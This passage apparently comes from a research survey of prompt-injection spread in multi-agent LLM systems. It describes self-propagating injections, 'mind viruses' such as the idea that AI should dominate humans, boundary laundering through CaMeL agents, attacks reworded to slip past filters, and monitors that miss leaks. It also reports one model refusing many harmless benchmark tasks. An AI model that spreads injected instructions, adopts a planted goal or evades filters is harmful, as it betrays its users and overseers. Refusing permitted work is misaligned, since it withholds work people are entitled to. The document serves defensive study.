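In a second experiment, 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs. One agent started with corrupted instructions, and the infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double, so even perfect transmission would take four turns for 10 agents and six for 50. The spread in the smallest town was therefore close to the fastest possible. But it depended on a weakness in the agents' memory, which recalled only the three most relevant, recent and important items. The infection spread this fast when the injection also corrupted the model's rating of importance. When the rating worked normally, the infection died out after three turns.

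### Naming the sender

Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM Tagging, in which the application puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent doesn't mistake it for one from the user. Tagging reduced attack success by only 5% on its own. It brought the success rate down to 3% when combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, and it stopped every attack when combined with a special symbol that separated the user's text from that of other agents.

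Those results come from handwritten attacks, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones may get through. Their test of the symbol without tagging is a reason to take the warning seriously. The symbol blocked every attempt at first, but after they changed the attack slightly, 76% of attempts succeeded.

Tagging also names only the last sender, so it can't restore the provenance that a subagent's report has lost.

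### Security against cooperation

An agent can avoid being infected by malicious instructions from other agents if it distrusts their messages, but it then cooperates less well. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory. Seven agents had roles such as project manager, literature reviewer and robot technician, and sent each other messages while working on a research task. After two messages, the researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot destroy the equipment. They never sent it first to the manager, whose authority would have helped the attack, or to the technician, who would probably have obeyed without telling anyone.

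One defence was a safety instruction in the system message. The other, which the team called a vaccine, was a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also warned the others. The team ran 36 simulations for each combination of defence and model, using five OpenAI models from 2024. They measured cooperation separately, as the share of odd but harmless requests that an agent accepted. The next table gives averages over the five models.

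| Defence | Simulations without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine cut the attack's success from 23.3% to 10%, with no measurable loss of cooperation. The two instructions reduced its success nearly as much but made agents refuse many harmless requests. The standard errors in the first column are 2 to 3 points, so the active vaccine's small lead over the instructions could be due to chance, but the difference in cooperation is much too large to be.

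The averages combine very different results from different models. On the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both instructions stopped every attack, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one. On GPT-3.5, the instructions made the laboratory less safe. GPT-4o mini failed half the time with or without the passive vaccine.

The paper's title suggests that security always reduces cooperation, but in its results only the written instructions did so. Accepting odd requests is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the whole team does its work.

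The agents in the laboratory mostly passed on the malicious instruction in their own words. In one defended simulation, a compromised agent sent the manager a detailed order. The manager left out the dangerous part and told a third agent only that someone had reported an emergency and that it should look out for unusual activity.

### How much each handover loses

If an injection survives each handover with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of surviving n handovers is

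P(survives n handovers) = pⁿ

If an instruction has a 60% chance of getting through each handover, it has a 36% chance of getting through two and about a 22% chance of getting through three. If the chance at each handover is 96%, it still has an 88% chance of getting through three. Even a modest change in the chance at each handover therefore makes a large difference over a long chain, and summaries, fixed output formats and shared memory could all cause such a change.

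Summarising should usually lower p, because a summary leaves things out. The best measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who followed 90 chains of up to five agents. The injected text survived 74% of handovers when a model had to rewrite it for the next agent, and later versions were vaguer and sounded less authoritative. It survived 86% of handovers as a link and 96% as an installable file, neither of which was rewritten by a model. At these rates, the text would survive four handovers 30% of the time if rewritten and 85% of the time as a file. The routes differed in other ways too, so rewriting may not account for the whole gap.

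Influence that isn't designed to spread can fade much faster. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how far one model's preferences as an evaluator carried over to others in a chain. In one run, the three successive factors were 0.254, 0.113 and 0.191, which multiply to 0.0055. By contrast, in the pipeline tested in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), injected content passed through four to six handovers before reaching any stage that could have stopped it.

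An injection can still work after being summarized, depending on which words the summary keeps. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 saved notes after reading an injection that told them to forward information. In a later session, they sent the information out in 11 of the 17 runs where the note held a plain instruction to do so, and in none of the 23 runs where the note asked for verification, contained a warning or left out the address. This is only a correlation, and each agent was reading its own notes, but a subagent's report could vary in the same ways. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines another problem, in which agents' handover summaries contain instructions that nobody gave, not even an attacker.

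A summary that looks harmless can also cause harm. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that at least 99% of compressed memories passed a toxicity filter, although some still led to toxic replies. The study concerned toxic language, and it is unknown whether the same holds for instructions.

A fixed output format could reduce p to almost zero. If the subagent comparing caterers may return only three prices and a number from 1 to 3 for its recommendation, no injected sentence can get through, though the recommendation can still be wrong. A format with a free-text field protects much less. *A Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites work showing that such fields have enough room for instructions. None of these experiments measured how much a fixed format affects an instruction's survival from one handover to the next.

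With shared memory, the probabilities no longer multiply. If the third agent can read the original text, its chance of being affected is 60% instead of 22%, whatever the agents before it did. Lee and Tiwari partly measured this effect by comparing full and partial message histories, and found a difference of about 20% in the expected direction. An infection that spreads through shared memory is also harder to monitor, because it never appears in the messages between agents.

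### Tests on models from 2026

The models tested by Lee and Tiwari and by Peigné and colleagues are now several generations old, but researchers have since tested newer ones. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant. The assistants had no contact with each other, so an injection could spread only if one assistant remembered it and wrote it into a document for its user, and another person then asked their own assistant to read that document. The table shows how often the injection reached each successive assistant, and the estimated chance that a chain continued for one more step.

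| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Chance of one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

The estimates in the last column are higher than the raw figures alone would give because many simulations ended before the chain did. They also describe the longest chain in each simulation, so a single document has a lower chance of passing the injection on. More importantly, the attack had outside help in keeping its wording intact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes copying without that help as lossy, since assistants paraphrase or omit parts of the text whenever they save it or write it out. The table therefore doesn't measure how well an injection survives when it depends only on the models to copy it.

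After reading an infected document, assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the attacker's goal in 69% of cases, and those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in all cases. The main limit on spread was that clean assistants rarely came across such documents. In larger groups of 30 assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, the injection still reached 60% to 80% of them. A few widely read documents caused most of the damage, and resetting an infected assistant's memory helped only briefly if the document stayed in circulation.

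Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and goals that spread because agents adopt them and persuade others. Their experiments began with one agent whose instructions they had already corrupted, so they did not test how an attacker first compromises an agent. In a team of six coding agents, harmless ideas such as a passion for whale conservation spread on most models. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread on Gemini 3 Flash but not on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ideas spread much less when the corrupted agent could reach the team only through one intermediary.

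They also built chains in which two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so only saved files carried over. Some ideas kept spreading for ten handovers while their content changed. An argument about American dominance, for example, turned into remarks about the type of computer the agents ran on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found the opposite loss, in which assistants kept the attacker's goal but reworded the instruction to pass it on. An attacker needs both the goal and the instruction to survive, and a single survival rate does not show which was lost.

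When the aim was a specific action instead of a belief, the rate of spread stayed fairly constant along the chain, but it depended heavily on where each agent had saved the text. Agents that had saved it in a file loaded into their system message infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. This fits the earlier finding that text has more influence when it is in a privileged position.

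Newer or more capable models are not reliably more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread these actions and removed the text from its own instructions, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In Zhang and colleagues' 2,250 trials on five models, the success rate was 63% overall, with a low of 40% for Kimi-K2.5 and a high of 84% for Minimax-M2.5. None of these studies covers the strongest models released since September 2026.

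Results differ on how much a warning helps. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions, and spread almost stopped, even after they tried to adapt their attacks to it. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the text. Zhang and colleagues tried warnings that OpenClaw users had published, and the strongest reduced success only from 65% to 37%. Their warnings were about untrusted content and configuration changes rather than spreading, and they used different models, so either difference could explain the gap. In their tests, the only defence that stopped the spread completely was isolating the agent's tools so that it could not permanently change its own settings. The results from the simulated laboratory are a reason to check how much any such warning reduces cooperation.

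These attacks took considerable effort to develop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 test jobs to find an attack that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna, and stopped searching on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The paper argues that stronger models make such attacks more expensive, but not impossible, to find. It also cites a report by OpenAI that injections which copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages had emerged during adversarial training of OpenAI's own models, though only in simulated tools.

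Papadopoulos and colleagues doubt that attackers have much use yet for instructions that spread between agents. In current coding teams, compromising one agent is often enough to control the computer they all share. Spreading becomes useful when an attacker can reach the agent with the payment card or the private files only through several others. Companies may adopt this arrangement partly for security.

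## Formal analysis: why separately protected agents can form an unprotected system

The experiments described so far measured how often attacks fool particular models, so their results may not hold for the next model. Another approach limits what an agent can do even when its model is fooled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security outside it, as an operating system does with untrusted programs. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It aims to guarantee that injected text can't add actions to what a single agent does. That guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent gives instructions to another.

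### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads that text instead. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, and the privileged model handles only the names, so it can ask the software to show the user a summary without reading the summary. Willison let the privileged model read an answer only if the software had checked that it belonged to a fixed list of categories, because such an answer can't contain an instruction.

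This design still lets an injection change the data that the quarantined model returns. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes this gap by recording where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

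1. The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the email in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address in the format the program specified.
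4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks it against a security policy. It has recorded that the address came from an email, so the policy can block the message or require the user's approval.

The records are labels called capabilities. The labels list a value's sources and the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A policy is a small function that takes one tool call and its labels as input and allows or denies the call.

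### Control-flow integrity

The main protection CaMeL offers is control-flow integrity, a term from older work on software security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the term to agents. It defines a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools an agent calls and in what order, given the results the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools.

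Untrusted data can still change a value, such as Bob's address, or determine which branch of the plan the agent takes. For example, a plan might be to book a caterer if one is available and otherwise to write to the office manager. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call an attack that exploits such a choice "branch steering" and class it as an attack on data flow, not control flow.

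In the caterers example, control-flow integrity would prevent a website from making the agent forward the manager's email, but the website could still get the quarantined model to recommend the wrong caterer, because the plan is to book whichever caterer that model recommends.

### The job-applicant example

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that agents can each have control-flow integrity while the system they form does not. Their co-author Ilia Shumailov had also worked on CaMeL. They studied hierarchical systems in which agents call other agents as tools, and defined such a system as

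M = (A, H, T)

where A is the set of agents, H is a tree that determines which agent may call which, and T is the set of tools. The user talks only to the agent at the top. Every other agent has exactly one parent, whose requests it treats as coming from its user. The parent treats the child's answer as ordinary tool output.

In the paper's example, an orchestrator can call a database agent and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. The user asks the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside address. All three agents use CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and have no security policies.

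The database agent's privileged model writes a program that fetches the applicants' records. The records, including the planted text, go into a variable that this model never reads. The database agent returns them to the orchestrator, which also keeps them in a variable. The orchestrator's program then has its quarantined model summarise the records, and the summary still contains the planted instruction. So far, both agents have followed the same plans they would have followed without the attack.

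Next, the orchestrator's program pastes the summary into a request asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model reads the planted text too. That model writes a program that sends Julie the Slack message and also emails the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It doesn't require role confusion, because the notification agent is supposed to obey its parent. The orchestrator's interpreter had recorded that the summary came from the database, but this record was not passed on with the text. Willison had warned in 2023 that anything derived from a quarantined model's output, even through a chain of other models, must be kept away from a model with tools.

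According to *CONTINUITY* (2026), security controls can be combined safely only if the guarantees of one control satisfy the assumptions of the next. This system doesn't meet that condition, because the notification agent's protection assumes that its user's message is trusted, whereas the orchestrator's protection covers only the orchestrator's own choice of actions, not the text it sends.

### The theorem and its proof

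Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under a mild assumption, any hierarchical system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity. This is true even if every agent in the system has control-flow integrity.

The assumption, called expressivity, has two parts. First, for any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and report the result. Second, for any two of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call one and then pass the other something that depends on the result. Child agents count as tools here. The assumption is reasonable because an agent that couldn't look something up and then use what it found would not be much use.

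The proof starts with the agent that has the untrusted tool. If this agent has a child, some request makes it fetch untrusted data and include the data in an instruction to the child. The child's plan then depends on untrusted data.

If the agent has no child, it must have a parent. Some request makes the parent ask the agent for data and then call it again with an instruction that depends on the answer. For example, an orchestrator might ask its web agent to compare caterers and then ask it for more details about the recommended one. If the orchestrator pastes the recommendation into the second request, the web agent's privileged model reads text influenced by a caterer's website. So the problem remains even if the agent that reads outside text is at the bottom of the hierarchy.

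The theorem proves only that, for some request, the system's plan depends on untrusted data. Users may never make that request, the model may not follow the injected text, and the affected agent may be unable to do any harm. For example, a web agent misled on its second call can still only browse the web.

The proof also assumes that if an instruction contains untrusted data, the plan depends on that data. This assumption is reasonable for free text, but less so if the data can only be one of three caterers' names. Someone could then work out a plan for each name in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count choosing between existing branches as a violation. The theorem is therefore most convincing for systems that pass free text between agents, and Willison's exception for fixed categories still looks sound.

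The result covers only hierarchies, not equal agents that message each other, agents that share a memory, or agents that call each other in a loop. The same failure seems possible wherever one agent's text becomes another's instruction, but Peters-Gill and colleagues leave the proof for such systems to future work.

The paper also tests agents without security policies. It defines full CaMeL security as control-flow integrity together with a policy enforced on every tool call, so a system without control-flow integrity lacks full security whatever its policy. A policy could still prevent the damage. For example, a fixed list of approved recipients would have blocked the email to the attacker. A policy that trusts any address supplied by the user might have allowed it, because the notification agent would have recorded the attacker's address as coming from its user.

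A policy could also forbid agents from putting untrusted text in instructions to other agents. The theorem would then no longer apply, because the agents couldn't do everything the expressivity assumption requires. But this ban alone would stop the orchestrator from passing on the summary.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a remedy, multi-CaMeL, which combines this ban with a separate route for data. Each call from a parent to a child has a message containing the instruction and a set of named variables containing the data. The child's privileged model reads only the message. Its program can fetch the variables when it runs, but the model never sees their contents.

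In the job-applicant example, the orchestrator would put the summary in a variable and ask the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent's program would send whatever the variable contained. Julie might receive a summary with a strange instruction in it, but no agent would treat that instruction as a request.

The interpreter enforces two rules, so the protection doesn't depend on the orchestrator's model sorting text correctly. The message must not depend on the output of any tool, which is enough for control-flow integrity. The variables must also keep their labels when they pass to another agent, which allows a policy to work across the whole system. For example, the agent with the payment card could ask the manager to approve any caterer whose name came from a website.

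The first rule is enough because the agents' plans can be combined into one plan for the whole system. Each call to a child, starting with those in the top agent's plan, can be replaced with that child's own plan until only ordinary tool calls remain. No message contains tool output, so every plan depends only on trusted information, and so does the combined plan. Untrusted data can determine which of two prepared messages a child receives, but it can't create a new message.

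### Attack rates on MultiAgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks. MultiAgentDojo keeps AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, which cover office work, Slack, banking and travel. It divides the tools in each area among two to four subagents and adds an orchestrator. The office tools, for example, go to an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent.

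The team tested five models, using the same model throughout each system. Combining the tasks with the attack goals gave 949 attempts for each model and type of protection. The next table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
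| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% corresponds to about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, and all nine or so involved boundary laundering. In one case, the user asked the system to send two people feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted the text of a website into its instruction to the Slack agent, which then sent another person a malicious link.

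Protecting each agent separately also stopped the attack from the OMNI-LEAK experiments in all five trials. Five trials are few, but the design explains the result, because the attack works only if the database agent opens a private table that isn't in its plan.

### How the guarantee can fail while the rate stays at 0.2%

The theorem shows that an attack route exists, while the benchmark measures how often particular attacks succeed on particular tasks. An attack can get through separately protected agents by boundary laundering only if the task makes one agent put outside text into an instruction to another, the injected part of that text survives any summarising, and the receiving model follows it. The receiving agent must also have the tool the attacker wants to use.

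Many AgentDojo tasks probably do not meet the first condition. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate that an AgentDojo task involves only 1.38 applications on average. MultiAgentDojo splits the tools roughly by application, so many tasks should need just one subagent and give the orchestrator little reason to pass text between subagents. Even when the orchestrator does pass text, an injected instruction to make a bank transfer has no effect if it reaches an agent that can only read files.

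The attacks are also fairly weak. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes its attacks as relatively simple, and MultiAgentDojo doesn't include attackers who adapt to the defence. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attempts without CaMeL, so its results can't show whether one type of protection is better than another. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general resistance. Almost all of the 12.9% average comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2025.

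Some attacks may also have failed because the agents' programs broke before they could send a dangerous instruction. With CaMeL in each agent, GPT-4.1 completed only 38% of ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't measure how much such failures lowered the attack success rate.

The risk in a real system could therefore be much higher or lower than 0.2%. If a company's orchestrator pastes database text into requests to a messaging agent every day, the most restrictive condition is always met. An attacker who knows this can target that task, and the success rate could then be far above the average. Peters-Gill and colleagues give no rate for the job-applicant example.

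Multi-CaMeL's design rules out boundary laundering if the interpreter works as intended, which is a stronger reason to trust the 0.0% attack success rate than the benchmark result alone. With no successes in 949 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for each model still extends to 0.4%.

Attackers who adapt to a defence would test it more strongly, but there is little published evidence from such tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) still listed an adaptive test of CaMeL as future work. In its preliminary trial of another defence that works outside the model, ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%.

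### The cost in usefulness

A CaMeL agent has to write its program before it sees any data, so it can't add a step when a result requires one. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on task completion on MultiAgentDojo, without attacks, and on AssetOpsBench. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 140 questions about industrial equipment for an orchestrator and four specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues left out 29 tasks that no system could complete as written, such as those that asked for missing data. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

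| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

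Most of the loss comes from using CaMeL at all. On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL in each agent lowered the average by 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this extra loss modest, which is fair for that benchmark. On MultiAgentDojo, however, the extra loss averages almost 9 points, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL in each agent.

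Success rates generally fell less for the strongest models. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks even though they contained no attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. On the other 45, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

Some failures came from subagents that answered a slightly different question, for example by returning data for nearby dates when data for the requested dates was missing. The orchestrator had already written its program, so it carried on as if the answer were correct. Without CaMeL, the orchestrator's model could have detected the mismatch.

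The website feedback task shows another problem with planning without reading. With multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator's model wrote the feedback before any agent had opened the websites, and praised the "clean design" of a page that contained little more than an email address. The attack failed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed, but the feedback was invented. The mistake was avoidable under multi-CaMeL, because the orchestrator could have asked its quarantined model to write the feedback from the page.

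The loss of usefulness may be larger in practice. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. On their own benchmark, where all 60 tasks do, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, so their results don't include this further loss.

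### What the guarantee leaves open

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee depends on an interpreter that tracks every influence on a value, but the current one misses some. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high.

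Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so untrusted data could influence a message that the interpreter treats as clean. However, an attacker can't write the privileged model's program, so an attack would work only if that program happened to contain a suitable gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and note that it affects their implementation, not the argument for the design.

Garby and colleagues also prove a stronger property, called noninterference, for programs in their own language for building agents. Roughly, it means that changing the untrusted input can't change the probabilities of the agent's trusted actions, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Multi-CaMeL doesn't have this property, because it allows branch steering. Garby and colleagues checked their proof by computer. Their test agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks.

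Actions that pass security checks individually can also form an unsafe plan within a single agent. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, which makes it hard to express a rule such as requiring someone to approve an action before the agent takes it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, most of which broke rules about order or completion. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, while their method, which checks the whole plan in advance, caught all seven. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that this type of gap exists but doesn't measure how often it matters.

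Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that a monitor cannot detect some violations even when it sees a whole run. In their example, an assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview, it leaks the reason, although each offer looks harmless. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs in which the user has the same free slots but different reasons for being busy. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore miss every leak of this kind. None of the six existing safeguards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compared runs.

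## Tests of defences: which single-model protections still work between agents

Multi-CaMeL rules out boundary laundering by design, but agents that use it complete fewer tasks. Other protections reduce task completion less, but researchers designed most of them for a single agent. Each relies on a cue, such as a correct role tag or a recognisable phrase, that may be missing after another agent rewrites the text.

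A rough formula separates two ways of helping:

expected damage = P(agent obeys) × damage the agent can then do

Hierarchy training, marking, filters and trust scores lower the chance that an agent obeys an injected instruction, while limits on tools lower the damage when it does. Keeping outside text away from the agent that acts can lower both.

### Results on a single agent

Two teams compared many of these defences on agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo in *AGENTSYS*. Weng and colleagues built AgentLure, a set of 320 attacks. In its tasks, the user leaves out details that the agent has to look up, and the injected text fits the material around it. The table gives the attack success rate and the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

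| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentLure: attack success | AgentLure: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% | 28.8% | 92.5% |
| Marking outside text | 35.2% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 92.5% |
| Repeating the user's request | 14.7% | 63.2% | 18.8% | 75.0% |
| Filter (PIGuard; InjecGuard) | 0.9% | 43.3% | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| Removing tools the request doesn't need | 8.3% | 61.5% | 8.8% | 65.0% |
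| Checking actions against a plan (DRIFT) | 1.3% | 58.5% | 8.1% | 80.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 30.0% | – | – |
| AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% | – | – |
| ARGUS | – | – | 3.8% | 87.5% |

The AgentSys and ARGUS results come from the teams that invented those defences, so those two rows deserve some caution. The best current models resist many fixed attacks without added defences, so the table is better for comparing defences than for estimating today's risk.

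### Training on the instruction hierarchy

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short program can check whether the model followed it. An attacking model writes, tests and revises a lower-ranked message meant to make the trained model break the instruction. The trained model earns a reward for following the instruction. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

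The team retrained GPT-5-Mini this way and had it attacked by 127 paid testers, who revised their attacks as they went. The testers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, or 7.1% when a monitor also checked each reply. On OpenAI's fixed set of injections in tool output, resistance rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The model's science and maths scores held steady, but its win rate in chat comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. An attacking model the team trained against the finished version still got steadily better at breaking it.

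The ranking works by elimination. If B_i is the set of replies still acceptable after the i-th source, and C_i is the set that satisfies that source's instructions, then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, or B_{i−1} if no reply satisfies both

A lower-ranked instruction counts unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule would let a web page add any request that no higher-ranked instruction rules out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is stricter because it gives tool output no authority by default. Most of the training tasks involve overt conflicts between instructions, so good results on them are weak evidence of how a model handles injections that fit in with the user's task.

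The ranking also has no separate level for messages from other agents. If a developer passes on a subagent's report as a user message, a model trained as intended will still follow an injected instruction that the subagent has repeated in it, provided that the instruction doesn't conflict with the system or developer message. If the developer tags the report as tool output instead, the model's resistance to explicit commands should carry over, though Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues didn't test messages from agents.

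*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction hierarchy to five levels, and the extra levels could in principle give other agents their own rank. But a rank applies to a whole message, and a subagent's report can mix its own findings with text from an untrusted source.

### Marking outside text

Marking, also called spotlighting, puts delimiters around outside text or encodes it so that the model can tell it is data. In both comparisons, attacks succeeded slightly more often with marking than with no defence. Either increase could be due to chance, but neither team found a benefit on this model. An added instruction to treat outside text as data did no better on AgentLure, where 33.1% of attacks succeeded. Weng and colleagues explain that their injections look like evidence the task needs,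 so the agent uses them despite the instruction.

Repeating the user's request after each tool result worked better, but on AgentLure it used 14 times as many tokens and the agent completed fewer tasks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues found that measures of this sort made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant with little loss of ability. After the model had hierarchy training, the measures added little resistance and reduced its ability more, and some reduced both.

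Software can mark outside text only if it can identify which words came from outside. A program that fetches a web page can do this, but a program that receives a subagent's report can mark only the whole report, because the subagent has already mixed the page's content into its own sentences. The orchestrator then gets a warning about everything the subagent wrote, including the information it needs to finish the job. Lee and Tiwari's sender tags had the same limitation.

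### Filters at the handovers

A filter inspects text before the model reads it and blocks or cleans whatever looks like an attack. On AgentDojo, PIGuard stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed a third fewer tasks. On AgentLure, InjecGuard reduced task completion less but let more attacks through.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, put one filter at six points inside a multi-agent system. A planner divides a question among three workers, which use a tool and a shared memory, and a final model combines their answers. The filter compares each sentence s of a text t with each phrase b on a list of 20 known attack phrases:

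risk(t) = max over s and b of cos(e(s), e(b))

Here e turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos measures how similar two such lists are. The filter blocks any text that scores 0.60 or more. It takes about 5 milliseconds and doesn't call another language model.

The team ran 30 questions per condition and counted an attack as successful if it got a harmless marker into the final answer. For attacks typed into the user's question, the filters cut the success rate from 80% to 3% on Qwen3-4B and from 77% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on 30 maths problems didn't change. When the team reworded the attacks to avoid the listed phrases, they still succeeded 57% to 67% of the time on the three models tested.

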